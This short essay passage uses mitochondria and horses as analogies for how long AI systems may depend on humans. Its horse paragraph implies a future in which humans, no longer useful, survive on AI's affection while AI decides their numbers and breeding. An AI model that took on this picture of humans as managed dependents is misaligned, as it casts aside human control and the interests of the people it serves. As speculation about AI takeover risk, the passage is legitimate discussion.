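*Monocercomonoides* is a rare example of a eukaryote that has lost its mitochondria. Almost all others have kept theirs, which suggests that dependence can last a very long time when a job is hard to replace. But AI companies are deliberately trying to automate human work, and there was no deliberate effort to replace mitochondria, so their billion-year partnership with cells is weak evidence about how long AI will depend on humans over the next few decades.

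Horses are a closer comparison, because engineers replaced them on purpose. Many of the remaining horses live with people who enjoy riding them or like having them around. Affection can therefore keep a partner alive after it stops being useful, but the owners decide how many horses there will be and which ones may breed.
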